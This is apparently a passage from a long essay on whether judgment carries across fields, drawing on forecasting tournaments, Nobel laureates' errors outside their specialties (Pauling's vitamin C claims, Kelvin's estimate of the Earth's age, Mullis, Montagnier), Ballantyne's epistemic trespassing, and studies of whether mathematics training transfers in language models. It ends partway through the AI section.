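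The Good Judgment Project's questions were mostly geopolitical. One was about whether Greece would leave the euro. A forecaster who does well on Greece and then on North Korea has certainly coped with a change of subject matter. But both questions call for much the same approach, which is to follow the news, look for precedents and guess what governments will do. The project therefore shows that some people are consistently good at forecasting world affairs. It doesn't show that they would be good at judging clinical trials. (As Mellers and colleagues found, superforecasters did well on laboratory tests of probability too, but those were short puzzles.)

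Later research has focused on identifying good forecasters sooner. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied a later IARPA tournament, again about geopolitics. More intelligent people made more accurate forecasts, so an intelligence test was useful before anyone had a track record. As results came in, past accuracy became the better predictor. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, also call past accuracy the best predictor of future accuracy.

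Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 40 ways of identifying skilled forecasters and grouped them into five types. The table lists them in rough order from most to least closely related to skill.

| Type of evidence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Brier scores on earlier questions |
| Agreement with others | How close someone's forecasts are to the crowd's |
| Behaviour | How often someone updates a forecast |
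| Personal traits | Intelligence, open-mindedness |
| Expertise | Knowledge tests, degrees, publications, self-ratings |

Expertise comes last, but a tournament is a poor test of it. An authority on Greek politics might be excellent on three questions about Greece and ordinary on the other hundred, which would hardly change their average. A degree also didn't distinguish people much, because 57 per cent of participants in the Good Judgment Project had postgraduate training. The order is a good guide for choosing someone to forecast every kind of political question, but a weaker guide for choosing whom to ask about Greece.

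Agreement with others is a useful measure of forecasting skill because nobody has to wait for the outcomes. It works because a crowd's average forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. But it could mislead the ministry in a field where most reviewers make the same mistake, because the few who avoided that mistake would look like the worst reviewers.

### A one-hour test of forecasting skill

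Identifying good forecasters through a tournament takes about a hundred questions and most of a year. Himmelstein, Tetlock and others have developed a one-hour replacement that combines puzzles with a few real forecasting questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports in its summary that the test explains 75 per cent of the variance in people's accuracy "about a wide variety of events". That would largely settle whether accuracy holds across subjects if it meant that people who forecast one subject well almost always forecast others well.

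In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues developed a test of forecasting skill by giving 1,194 people puzzles and forecasting questions over several weeks. The questions covered subjects including finance, politics, technology and energy. One asked how much American food prices would rise over the 12 months to May 2024. People answered each question with five numbers in increasing order, from one the true figure would probably exceed to one it would probably stay below. They scored better for numbers close to the true figure, and lost more if it fell far outside their range.

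Some of the puzzles were about probability. One measured a tendency to think that 9 chances in 100 are better than 1 in 10, because 9 is the bigger number. Another tested whether people changed their estimates by the right amount after getting new information. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) compared people's results on the puzzles with their accuracy on the forecasting questions in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*. Squaring the correlation between the two gives the share of the variance in accuracy that the puzzle results explain.

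| Predictor of accuracy | People | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All puzzles (pilot study, 103 minutes) | 170 | 0.70 | 49% |
| Quickest useful puzzles (pilot study, 17 minutes) | 170 | 0.61 | 37% |
| All puzzles (main study) | 1,194 | 0.67 | 45% |

These are high correlations for psychology, but they are well below the 0.87 or so needed to explain 75 per cent of the variation. The difference probably comes mainly from the real forecasting questions in the one-hour test. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose writer took part in the Good Judgment Project, describes a version of the test that explained over 60 per cent of the variation with forecasting questions included and about 40 per cent with puzzles alone.

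The 75 per cent may be a raw figure or one corrected for noise. A correlation of 0.87 would be remarkable if it were raw, because luck has a large effect on a few dozen forecasts, but less surprising if it had been corrected.

Either way, the figure is for all the events together, not for separate subjects. Suppose that skill at forecasting politics is unrelated to skill at forecasting energy prices. If a test and next month's questions both cover the two subjects, people with a high average on the test will still tend to have a high average next month, because each person's skill in each subject predicts their later results in that subject. The test could predict overall accuracy almost perfectly, even if we couldn't use someone's accuracy in politics to predict their accuracy in energy prices.

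The statistical models don't settle this either. Setti and colleagues describe each person's forecasting ability with a single number for all subjects, so they assume a general skill. Merkle and colleagues make a similar assumption about the puzzles. They call it "surely incorrect" but use it because they want one score that predicts accuracy.

People's puzzle scores predict their average accuracy on questions about subjects such as food prices and elections rather well, even though the puzzles contain no facts about those subjects. This is the best evidence in these data for a general skill, because it would be surprising if accuracy depended mostly on knowing each subject.

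But the questions have more in common than their subjects suggest. According to Merkle and colleagues, all of them asked for the future value of something that people can track over time, such as the price of food or energy. A forecaster can answer nearly all of these by looking up the latest figure, checking how much it usually moves in a month, and allowing for that much movement in either direction. A reviewer who has to decide whether a diet study chose a fair comparison group can't use this method.

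The puzzles are also better at identifying bad forecasters than the best ones. Merkle and colleagues found that most of them gave more information about people of below-average ability, and Telling the Future makes the same point about the test as a whole. The general skill may therefore consist largely of avoiding gross errors, such as giving a range that is far too narrow. The ministry could use such a test to reject weak candidates, but would have more trouble choosing among strong ones. Only two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on it, despite their outstanding records.

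The researchers could get much closer to an answer by scoring each subject separately. Suppose that people forecast energy and politics in spring and again in autumn. Invented results might look like this:

| Spring questions | Autumn questions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Energy | 0.60 |
| Politics | Politics | 0.50 |
| Energy | Politics | 0.40 |

The correlations within a subject show how far noise and the passage of time weaken the match when the subject stays the same. Using them as the reliabilities in Spearman's correction gives a correlation between the two skills of 0.40 / √(0.60 × 0.50), or about 0.73. Skill would then be mostly general, with a substantial part specific to each subject. If the last figure in the table were 0.10 instead of 0.40, the corrected correlation would be only 0.18, and a record in energy forecasting would be nearly useless for choosing political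 forecasters. People's overall accuracy could be very stable in both cases.

### Forecasting threats to humanity

Comparisons of superforecasters with specialists are often unfair because they compare the average forecast of a crowd with the forecasts of individuals. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of such comparisons, found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. The forecasters had an advantage of about 3 per cent.

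In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped set up, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It compared the two groups on much more varied subjects than the Good Judgment Project had covered. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence, and trying to persuade one another.

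By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. These were about biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results. Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

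The near-tie in overall scores suggests that general forecasting skill can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, at least when people have months to read and argue. But the results differed greatly between subjects. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
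| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many fields) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by much more. If these had been yes-or-no questions, the group probabilities would have given average Brier scores of about 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for specialists. Answering 50 per cent every time would have given 0.25.

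The superforecasters came closer than the specialists on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the specialists expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the specialists expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

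In all these cases, superforecasters expected less change than specialists did, which made them more accurate where technology progressed less than expected and less accurate where it progressed faster. They may simply have tended to expect little change, rather than being good at telling fast-moving fields from slow ones. That tendency usually helps accuracy. In this tournament, individual forecasters couldn't beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

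A reviewer's record can therefore reflect both skill and a bias that happens to suit the field, such as doubting everything where most claims are false. To tell them apart, the ministry should check the reviewer's accuracy on claims that turned out to be true, as well as overall.

Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing one group over the other. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Combining forecasts probably works best when people make different mistakes. It couldn't have corrected the forecasts about AI, because nearly everyone erred in the same direction.

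Accuracy on the 38 quick questions did not show whose opinions about the distant future to trust, although the organizers had also hoped it would. It had almost no correlation with how likely participants thought various catastrophes were by 2100, and the most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

This shows only that the more accurate participants had no distinctive view for others to adopt. It doesn't show that skill fails to carry over from short forecasts to long ones, because nobody yet knows who was right about 2100. Even the lack of a distinctive view is uncertain, because nearly all the participants were good forecasters and there were only 38 questions, so noise and the narrow range of skill could have hidden a real pattern. If a pattern had appeared, it might have reflected a shared habit of expecting little change, which would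 be a weak reason to believe that disasters are unlikely.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance, and specialists gave it 9 per cent.

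## Eminent scientists who went wrong outside their field

People who doubt that good judgment carries over from one field to another often point to Nobel laureates. Some winners of the science prizes have gone on to believe things that almost every expert rejects, such as that water retains a "memory" of substances once dissolved in it. In *Nobelists Gone Wild*, Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues take this "Nobel disease" as evidence that critical thinking can be surprisingly specific to one domain.

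Stories about eminent scientists who went wrong outside their field are usually told as jokes, which makes it hard to see what went wrong. The scientist may not know the new field, may use a familiar method where it doesn't fit, may be too confident, or may no longer have anyone around who is willing to object. If a prize-winning chemist offered to judge diet claims for a ministry, the ministry would want to know which of these problems to guard against.

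### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

Pauling won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on chemical bonds. In 1941 doctors had diagnosed him with a kidney disease, which he brought under control with a low-protein, salt-free diet and vitamin supplements. According to Lilienfeld and colleagues, he credited the supplements. He came to believe that large doses of vitamin C could prevent colds and prolong the lives of people with cancer.

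To test the claim about cancer, he worked with Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon. Cameron and Pauling (1976), in *Supplemental Ascorbate in the Supportive Treatment of Cancer*, reported on 100 patients who took about 10 grams of vitamin C a day after their doctors had given up on conventional treatment. For each patient, another doctor searched the hospital's records for ten past patients of the same sex, with the same cancer and, with some exceptions, of about the same age. (Lilienfeld and colleagues wrongly say that the patients were not matched by age.) The patients on vitamin C survived an average of 204 days after doctors judged them untreatable, compared with 50 days for the past patients. Sixteen per cent of those on vitamin C lived more than a year, compared with 0.3 per cent of the past patients.

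The doctor who chose the comparison patients didn't know how long they had lived, a sensible precaution. But she had to work out from old notes when each patient had become untreatable, and one of the dates she could use was the final admission for terminal care. Suppose two patients with the same cancer both die on 1 July. One starts vitamin C on 1 January, when doctors stop conventional treatment, and survives for 181 days. The other's notes give no clear date until a final admission on 1 June, so that patient is counted as surviving for 30 days. Vitamin C would then seem to multiply survival by six even if it did nothing. Something like this may well have happened, because *The Vitamin C Cancer Study That Started It All* reports that a fifth of the comparison patients died within a few days of being declared terminal, but none of the treated patients did.

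Cameron and Pauling acknowledged that they had not randomized, but believed both groups were close to random samples of the hospital's terminal patients. They also calculated that chance would produce so large a difference less than one time in 10,000. That calculation rules out luck, but not a difference in the two groups' starting dates.

They then fitted the survival times with the curve e^(−at), which chemists know from simple reactions and radioactive decay. The constant a was 0.021 per day for patients without vitamin C and about 0.007 for most of those with it, so they concluded that the vitamin cut these patients' death rate to a third. The curve fits the comparison group well, since it implies an average survival of 1/0.021, or 48 days. But a chemist who compares two reactions knows that the samples were the same to begin with, whereas nobody knew whether the two groups of patients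 were alike at the start.

Pauling did ask for better evidence. From 1973 he urged the National Cancer Institute to sponsor a randomized trial in which neither patients nor doctors would know who was getting the vitamin, and the Mayo Clinic eventually ran one. Creagan, Moertel and colleagues (1979), in *Failure of high-dose vitamin C (ascorbic acid) therapy to benefit patients*, compared 60 patients on vitamin C with 63 on a placebo and found no appreciable difference.

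The next day, Pauling objected that patients in the trial had already had chemotherapy, which he thought damaged the natural defences through which vitamin C worked. *Linus Pauling Rebuts New Mayo Study on Vitamin C* (1979), a press release from the Linus Pauling Institute of Science and Medicine, quotes a letter of August 1978 in which he had already warned the Mayo Clinic about this. But he also claimed that the trial showed how much chemotherapy weakens the vitamin's effect. The trial could show that only if vitamin C worked in patients who had not had chemotherapy, which was the point in dispute.

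The Mayo Clinic then tested such patients. Moertel, Fleming and colleagues (1985), in *High-dose vitamin C versus placebo in the treatment of patients*, randomly assigned 100 people with advanced bowel cancer, none of whom had received chemotherapy, to vitamin C or a placebo. Those on vitamin C lived no longer, and their disease progressed just as fast. Pauling had called for such a trial but rejected its result. Richards (1991), in *The Second Mayo Clinic Trial*, quotes his letter to the journal's editor, in which he called the paper "fraudulent" and wrote of a "conspiracy to suppress the truth". He had some reason to be annoyed, because journalists had received the paper three days before he did.

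One objection to the Mayo trials still has some force. The Mayo patients only swallowed vitamin C, while Cameron usually gave it intravenously for about the first ten days, according to *Systematic Review of Intravenous Ascorbate in Cancer Clinical Trials*. Healio's *High-dose IV vitamin C doubles pancreatic cancer survival* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which adding high-dose infusions to chemotherapy nearly doubled survival. The National Cancer Institute's *Intravenous Vitamin C (PDQ®)* describes early results as promising but the trials as lacking rigour.

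Even if larger trials confirm the benefit, they won't show that Pauling reasoned well. The patients in the recent trial were having chemotherapy, which he had expected to interfere with vitamin C. His original comparison could also have looked just as impressive if the vitamin had been useless.

### Lord Kelvin and the age of the Earth

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, made a subtler mistake. In 1862 he set out to calculate the Earth's age from its heat. He assumed that it had begun as molten rock, had solidified, and had been cooling by conduction ever since. The longer it had cooled, the more gently the temperature should rise as a miner goes down:

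age = T² / (π × κ × G²)

T is the starting temperature, which Kelvin put at about 7,000°F. G is how fast the temperature rises with depth, about 1°F for every 50 feet. κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock, and he used 400 square feet a year. These figures give an age for the Earth of about 98 million years. He allowed for anything from 20 to 400 million, but by 1897 he had narrowed the range to between 20 and 40 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

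Kelvin's mathematics was correct, but his estimate of the Earth's age was wrong, mainly because he assumed that heat reaches the surface only by conduction. Hot rock deep in the Earth also circulates slowly and carries heat upwards. In 1895 John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, showed that if heat moved more easily through the interior than through the crust, the same measurements would fit an Earth billions of years old. Adding the heat from radioactivity to Kelvin's solid, conducting Earth would have changed his answer very little, although many people think the discovery of radioactivity is what overturned it.

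Kelvin can't be blamed for not knowing what the Earth's deep interior was like, because nobody in 1862 knew. But geologists had other evidence, thick layers of sediment that seemed to need far more than 20 million years to form. Kelvin became more confident, although when two methods disagree that much, one of them probably rests on a false assumption and both sides should become less sure.

### Kary Mullis and HIV

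Kary Mullis shared the 1993 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for inventing the polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, which turns a tiny amount of DNA into billions of copies. In his 1998 autobiography he denied that HIV causes AIDS. According to Lilienfeld and colleagues, he doubted that the virus played much of a role because, he argued, it is barely detectable in people with AIDS.

A virus can be multiplying rapidly even when little of it is present at any one moment, just as a bath with the tap running and the plug out may hold only an inch of water while hundreds of litres flow through it. By the mid-1990s, researchers had found that an untreated HIV patient typically produces billions of virus particles a day, and drugs that block the virus had begun to cut deaths sharply. PCR helped make it possible to measure HIV in blood, so Mullis was unusually well placed to understand the evidence he was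 dismissing.

He also recalled asking colleagues for a paper he could cite to show that HIV causes AIDS, and never getting one that satisfied him. A single experiment sometimes settles a question in a biochemistry laboratory, but nobody could deliberately infect people with HIV to see what happened. The evidence that it causes AIDS came from many separate findings, including the illnesses of people who had caught it from blood transfusions.

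Mullis also believed in astrology and doubted that people were warming the climate, which makes it less likely that his mistakes came from ignorance of virology in particular. He may simply have enjoyed disagreeing with experts.

### Luc Montagnier and signals in water

Montagnier shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in Medicine for discovering HIV. A year later, he published a paper claiming that DNA from bacteria and viruses gives off electromagnetic waves after dilution in water. He later said he could still detect a signal at a dilution of 10⁻¹⁸, when no DNA molecules were left, and that water has memory.

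If a tube starts with a trillion molecules of DNA, an equal volume of the liquid after that much dilution will contain an average of one-millionth of a molecule, so the signal can't be coming from DNA in the tube. Montagnier concluded that the DNA had left some trace in the water. His equipment was far more likely picking up something else, such as electrical noise. The obvious check is to have someone else label the tubes, so that the person looking for signals doesn't know which ones ever held DNA. A similar claim by the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste had already failed this check. He reported in 1988 that antibodies still had effects after extreme dilution, but the effects vanished when investigators from the journal *Nature* hid the labels.

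Critics had little chance to raise such points before Montagnier published. According to Lilienfeld and colleagues, he had founded and edited the journal, which accepted his paper two days after he submitted it.

### Distance from home

The table gives a rough diagnosis of each case. It omits overconfidence, which all four scientists showed.

| | Distance from own field | Missing knowledge | Misapplied method | Critics |
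|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauling | Far: chemistry to cancer trials | How start dates distort survival | Treated patients like matched chemical samples | Accused them of fraud |
| Kelvin | Middling: physics to geology | The Earth's interior, which nobody knew | Used an equation for a solid that only conducts heat | Gave little weight to the geologists |
| Mullis | Near: biochemistry to virology | Had access to it but rejected it | Wanted one decisive paper | Dismissed them |
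| Montagnier | None, or very little | Probably little | Ignored what the dilution implied | Published in his own journal |

Some of these errors were close to the scientist's own field, though we would expect most to be in distant fields if they arose because skill doesn't carry over that far. Montagnier's claims were about viral DNA, which he had studied for decades. Lilienfeld and colleagues also include Louis Ignarro, who won a prize for work on nitric oxide and then promoted a supplement that supposedly helps the body produce it. He had received at least $15 million from the manufacturer by 2012, so his case looks more like a conflict of interest than a failure to carry skill into another field.

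The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen fits the theory better. He shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in medicine for studying animal behaviour, then used similar methods of observation on autistic children. He concluded that autism came from a poor bond between mother and child, and recommended that parents hold their children for long periods, even if the children resisted. Evidence was already growing that autism was mainly genetic and neurological. The therapy has physically harmed some children.

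Overconfidence is the one feature all these cases share, partly because of how people choose them. Lilienfeld and colleagues looked for laureates who held odd ideas with conviction for much of their careers, so they would have excluded a laureate who proposed a strange theory and soon dropped it.

### What a handful of cases can prove

Lilienfeld and colleagues argue that excellent critical thinking in one field does not necessarily extend to others. They take critical thinking to include the ability to correct for one's own biases. Their argument is roughly that winning a Nobel Prize in science takes at least some critical thinking in the winner's own field, yet these laureates failed to think critically about something else.

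That conclusion includes the words "not necessarily", so a single case would prove it. But the premise about what it takes to win is weaker than it looks, because a scientist can win for one brilliant idea and leave other people to find the flaws in the rest. Pauling once said that his method was to have lots of ideas and throw away the bad ones. In early 1953 he published an incorrect three-stranded structure for DNA, and within months James Watson and Francis Crick published the correct one. His judgment may have been no better in chemistry than in medicine, but in chemistry rivals corrected him quickly.

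Lilienfeld and colleagues offer several explanations of why brilliant people believe foolish things:

- Intelligent people don't always bother to check their own ideas.
- Clever people are good at inventing arguments for what they already want to believe.
- Success can make people feel that they know everything and can't be wrong.
- Openness to new ideas helps scientists make discoveries, but in extreme forms it goes with irrational beliefs.
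- Admirers stop questioning a famous scientist, who then has less reason to doubt.

Most of these explanations are plausible, but they don't all support the idea that critical thinking is specific to a domain. For example, someone who is too open to strange ideas would probably be too open to them in every field. Lilienfeld and colleagues call intelligence and rationality largely independent, although the longer tests described earlier showed a substantial correlation between them. They also admit they know of no systematic evidence that laureates are more narcissistic than other people.

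They also acknowledge that nobody knows whether laureates are more prone to odd beliefs than other scientists. They give seven case histories and list 14 more laureates in a table. Those 21 are about 3 per cent of the more than 600 science laureates, which could easily be lower than the rate among other scientists or the public. A lower rate would be evidence that good judgment does carry over. But 3 per cent isn't a proper estimate, because nobody has checked the other laureates. Some of the 21 are also doubtful examples. The physicist Lord Rayleigh is included because he was fond of parapsychology and led a society that investigated it, but investigating something that turns out to be false isn't necessarily a mistake.

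A proper study would compare all the science laureates with scientists of similar age and achievement who never won, such as people nominated several times. Researchers would collect what both groups had said in public about other fields. Specialists would then rate each claim against the evidence available at the time, without knowing who had made it. They would have to count sensible claims as well as foolish ones, because journalists ask laureates about all kinds of subjects. Suppose a typical laureate makes 40 public claims about other fields and 4 are absurd, while a typical runner-up makes 10 and 1 is absurd. Laureates would produce four times as many embarrassing stories, but 10 per cent of each group's claims would be absurd.

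Comparing the same laureates before and after they won would help to show whether the prize itself harms their judgment. But it would still be weak evidence on whether skill in one field predicts skill in another among ordinary scientists, because laureates come from such a narrow range at the top.

### The argument against trespassing

Even without knowing how often experts go wrong outside their field, we can ask whether they are entitled to be confident there. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, argues that they usually aren't. He uses "epistemic trespassing" for what experts do when they pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. His argument is about experts who realize that they are doing this, and it has six steps:

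1. To answer a field's questions reliably, a person needs enough of its evidence and enough skill to interpret that evidence.
2. Many important questions are "hybridized", which means that they call for evidence or skills from more than one field.
3. An expert in one of these fields usually lacks some of the evidence or skills of the others.
4. An expert who realizes this has reason to think that his or her opinion wasn't formed in a reliable way.
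5. That is a reason to be less confident, unless the expert has a good defence.
6. Good defences are rare.

Most experts should therefore either learn the other field or stop giving confident answers to hybridized questions. One of Ballantyne's examples is free will, which was once studied mainly by philosophers but is now also studied by neuroscientists and psychologists. Ballantyne objects only to confident answers, so a philosopher can still investigate the question or say what would follow if the neuroscientists were right.

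The argument depends mostly on the step about defences, and he considers three. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. That is reasonable about astrology, but people find it easy to dismiss a field they don't understand. The second is that the expert already has conclusive evidence, but then it would be odd that informed people were still arguing. The third is that the expert's skills carry over.

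Ballantyne accepts that skills sometimes carry over from one field to another. In an experiment from 1908, repeated in 1941, boys shot at a target under water, where the bending of light makes things appear in the wrong place. Boys who had learned why this happens adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. In a 1991 study by the psychologist Samuel Wineburg, historians read conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other periods did better than high-school students.

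But experts can't tell by introspection whether their skill has carried over, and a newcomer has no record in the new field to check. Ballantyne compares such an expert to a classical pianist who claims to play jazz without having studied it. We would want to hear the pianist play jazz before believing the claim. His conclusion requires only that experts often can't know whether their skill has carried over, which the studies of transfer support fairly well. It can hold even if some skill does carry over. Pauling's story, which Ballantyne also cites, adds little support.

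An expert's overreach can also harm other people. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, describes the trial of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat on a guard in 1988. To convict him of attempted murder, the jury had to believe that his spit could have killed the guard, although saliva does not transmit HIV. The court admitted four people as experts on HIV. Two of them, a psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon, had read about AIDS but had no training in infectious diseases. Both testified that a person could catch HIV from being spat on. The only witness who ran research on HIV said that nobody had ever shown this. The jury convicted Weeks, and three higher courts upheld the verdict.

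The philosopher Mikkel Gerken advises experts to make clear when they are speaking outside their field. Satta thinks this isn't enough in court, and that expert witnesses should not make claims outside their field at all. The case supports him, because the surgeon admitted that she had no formal training in infectious diseases and the jury still convicted.

### Who owns a field?

One reply to Ballantyne is that the metaphor of trespassing makes fields look more separate than they are. A specialist in blood diseases may reject a cancer specialist's plan for a transplant because the patient is too badly nourished to survive it. The blood specialist has overruled an expert in another field, but used knowledge that all doctors share. A family doctor who tells patients that vaccines don't cause autism isn't a vaccine researcher, but knows enough to read the research and to recognize who the researchers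 are. On this view, experts may speak about a neighbouring field as far as their own training covers it, and colleagues shouldn't treat them as intruders.

Ballantyne could accept most of this useful correction, since by his definition people who share the relevant knowledge aren't trespassing. But overlap between fields can also mislead people. Mullis and Montagnier both had relevant training and still went wrong, and a drug reviewer who turns to diet has relevant training too.

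The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* that a field's members decide in practice who counts as an expert, and that they may be wrong about themselves. He calls this "epistemic squatting". His examples include a school of economists whose models bore little resemblance to reality, but who cited one another and won Nobel Prizes. If outsiders had to defer to the recognized experts, they could never expose such a group.

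Smith also thinks Ballantyne neglects the benefits of trespassing. Outsiders bring new ideas, put pressure on insiders to improve, and care less about fitting in. In one study, researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear more comfortable, and each group had more novel ideas for the other groups' gear than for its own. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the sociologist and writer Zeynep Tufekci argued for masks, against official advice that health authorities later reversed.

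Part of this objection fails because Ballantyne doesn't tell outsiders to stop investigating or suggesting ideas. A roofer can propose a better knee pad without being sure that it will work. Smith's list of successful outsiders, like the list of Nobel laureates who went wrong, also can't show how often outsiders succeed. People remember Tufekci because she was right, and have forgotten most of the outsiders who were wrong.

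In at least one case, we know how often outsiders succeeded. The company InnoCentive posted 21 problems online that chemists at the drug maker Eli Lilly had failed to solve, and outsiders solved just over a third of them. That is impressive, but the company could check each solution before using it. The ministry could safely invite anyone to suggest flaws in a diet study if it could check them, but it would need much stronger evidence before letting an outsider give the final verdict.

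Smith's question about who owns a field is harder to answer. Ballantyne allows experts to ignore a field if they have good reason to think it worthless, but they may need to learn a lot about it to be sure. The best evidence of a field's worth is usually how well its claims have held up in independent tests.

### A physicist and the dinosaurs

Ballantyne's list of hybridized questions includes what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, about 66 million years ago. The answer that most scientists now accept came largely from an outsider, Luis Alvarez, who had won the 1968 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on subatomic particles. His son Walter, a geologist, had found a thin layer of clay in Italy that marked the extinction, and they wanted to know how long it had taken to form.

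Luis Alvarez suggested measuring the iridium in the layer, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. If meteorite dust falls at a steady rate, the amount of iridium should show how long the layer took to form. Two nuclear chemists, Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, made the measurements and found about 30 times the normal level, far too much for a steady fall of dust. In 1980 the four proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block the sunlight.

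Like Kelvin, Alvarez brought a physicist's methods to a question about the Earth's past, and he was not much more modest. In 1988 he told the *New York Times* that palaeontologists were more like stamp collectors than good scientists. But he had worked with a geologist from the start, and he gave up his assumption that dust from space fell at a steady rate when the measurements didn't fit it.

Ballantyne recommends this kind of partnership because a colleague from the other field can supply evidence and criticism that the outsider lacks. He calls it an "easement", after the legal right to cross someone else's land. Such a partnership can still fail. Pauling's partner, Cameron, treated cancer patients but already believed in vitamin C. A partner with no stake in the theory would have been more useful, especially one who knew how to design trials.

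The asteroid theory also made predictions that its critics could test. An impact should have left extra iridium in the same layer all over the world, and researchers found it at site after site. It should also have left an enormous crater, unless the sea floor that held it had since been destroyed. In 1991 geologists identified a crater of the right age, about 180 kilometres wide, buried under the coast of Mexico.

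## Does reasoning ability carry over in AI models?

Researchers can train a copy of an AI model on one subject, such as chemistry, and then test both the copy and the original on other tasks, such as judging cancer trials. Any real difference between the two comes from the training. Researchers can't run this experiment on people, because they can't copy a person. AI models also take tests quickly and cheaply, so researchers can compare the scores of hundreds of models on the same tests, called benchmarks.

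A ministry that wanted an AI model to review diet studies could use both kinds of evidence. Training experiments would help it decide whether to train a model on drug trials first, and correlations would help it choose between models based on their scores.

### Training on mathematics

AI developers train their models heavily on mathematics, partly because a computer can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training improves other abilities. They trained copies of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, using different methods.

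Some copies went through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learned to imitate worked solutions word by word. A larger model had written the solutions, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. Another copy went through reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and became more likely to write ones like those that had reached the right answer.

The table gives percentage scores on some of the tests. The imitating copy in it learned from solutions with long reasoning.

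| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognizing made-up content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies of the model improved greatly at competition mathematics. On the study's eight tests outside mathematics, training with rewards raised the scores on all eight, while training by imitation lowered them on six.

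Huan and colleagues summarize such results with a transferability index:

index = 100 × average relative gain on other tests / average relative gain on mathematics tests

A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the starting score, so a rise from 40 to 50 per cent is a gain of 25 per cent. A model that gains 50 per cent in mathematics and 10 per cent elsewhere has an index of 20. A negative index means the model got better at mathematics and worse at other things. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, the index was 29 for the rewarded copy and −41 for the copy that imitated long solutions.

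On other reasoning tasks, the index is much less informative. Huan and colleagues report an index of 80 for the rewarded copy and 69 for the imitating one, but the scores in their paper give about 84 and 86. Both figures depend almost entirely on the planning test. The original model scored very low on that test, but this may be because it often failed to put its answers in the required form, not because it couldn't plan. Without that test, the index is about 15 for the rewarded copy and about zero for the imitating one.

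The index can also be very high just because a model learned little mathematics. A copy that imitated solutions without long reasoning gained only 18 per cent in mathematics, and its index for other reasoning tasks was 742.

Huan and colleagues think training by reward worked better than training by imitation because reward strengthens what a model already does, whereas imitation pulls it towards another model's way of writing. They found that reward changed the model's next-word probabilities less than imitation did. On mathematics problems, reward mostly changed the use of words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also changed many words unrelated to the task.

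They also measured how far the model's internal activity had shifted. On mathematics, training with reward shifted it less than half as far as training the model to imitate long solutions. But on tasks that need little reasoning, the two copies had shifted almost equally far (36.9 and 38.2 on the researchers' scale), although one had improved and the other had got much worse. The size of the shift therefore can't fully explain the difference in performance.

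Training a model to imitate worked solutions can help or harm its reasoning in other fields. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, trained a model on short worked solutions. It scored 72 per cent on school arithmetic problems, compared with 41 per cent for a similar model without the mathematics training, but it did worse on six of eight tests of general reasoning. They also tested LIMO, a model trained to imitate only 817 long solutions full of checking and self-correction. LIMO improved by about 10 per cent on graduate-level science and 12 per cent on logic, and also wrote longer answers in other subjects.

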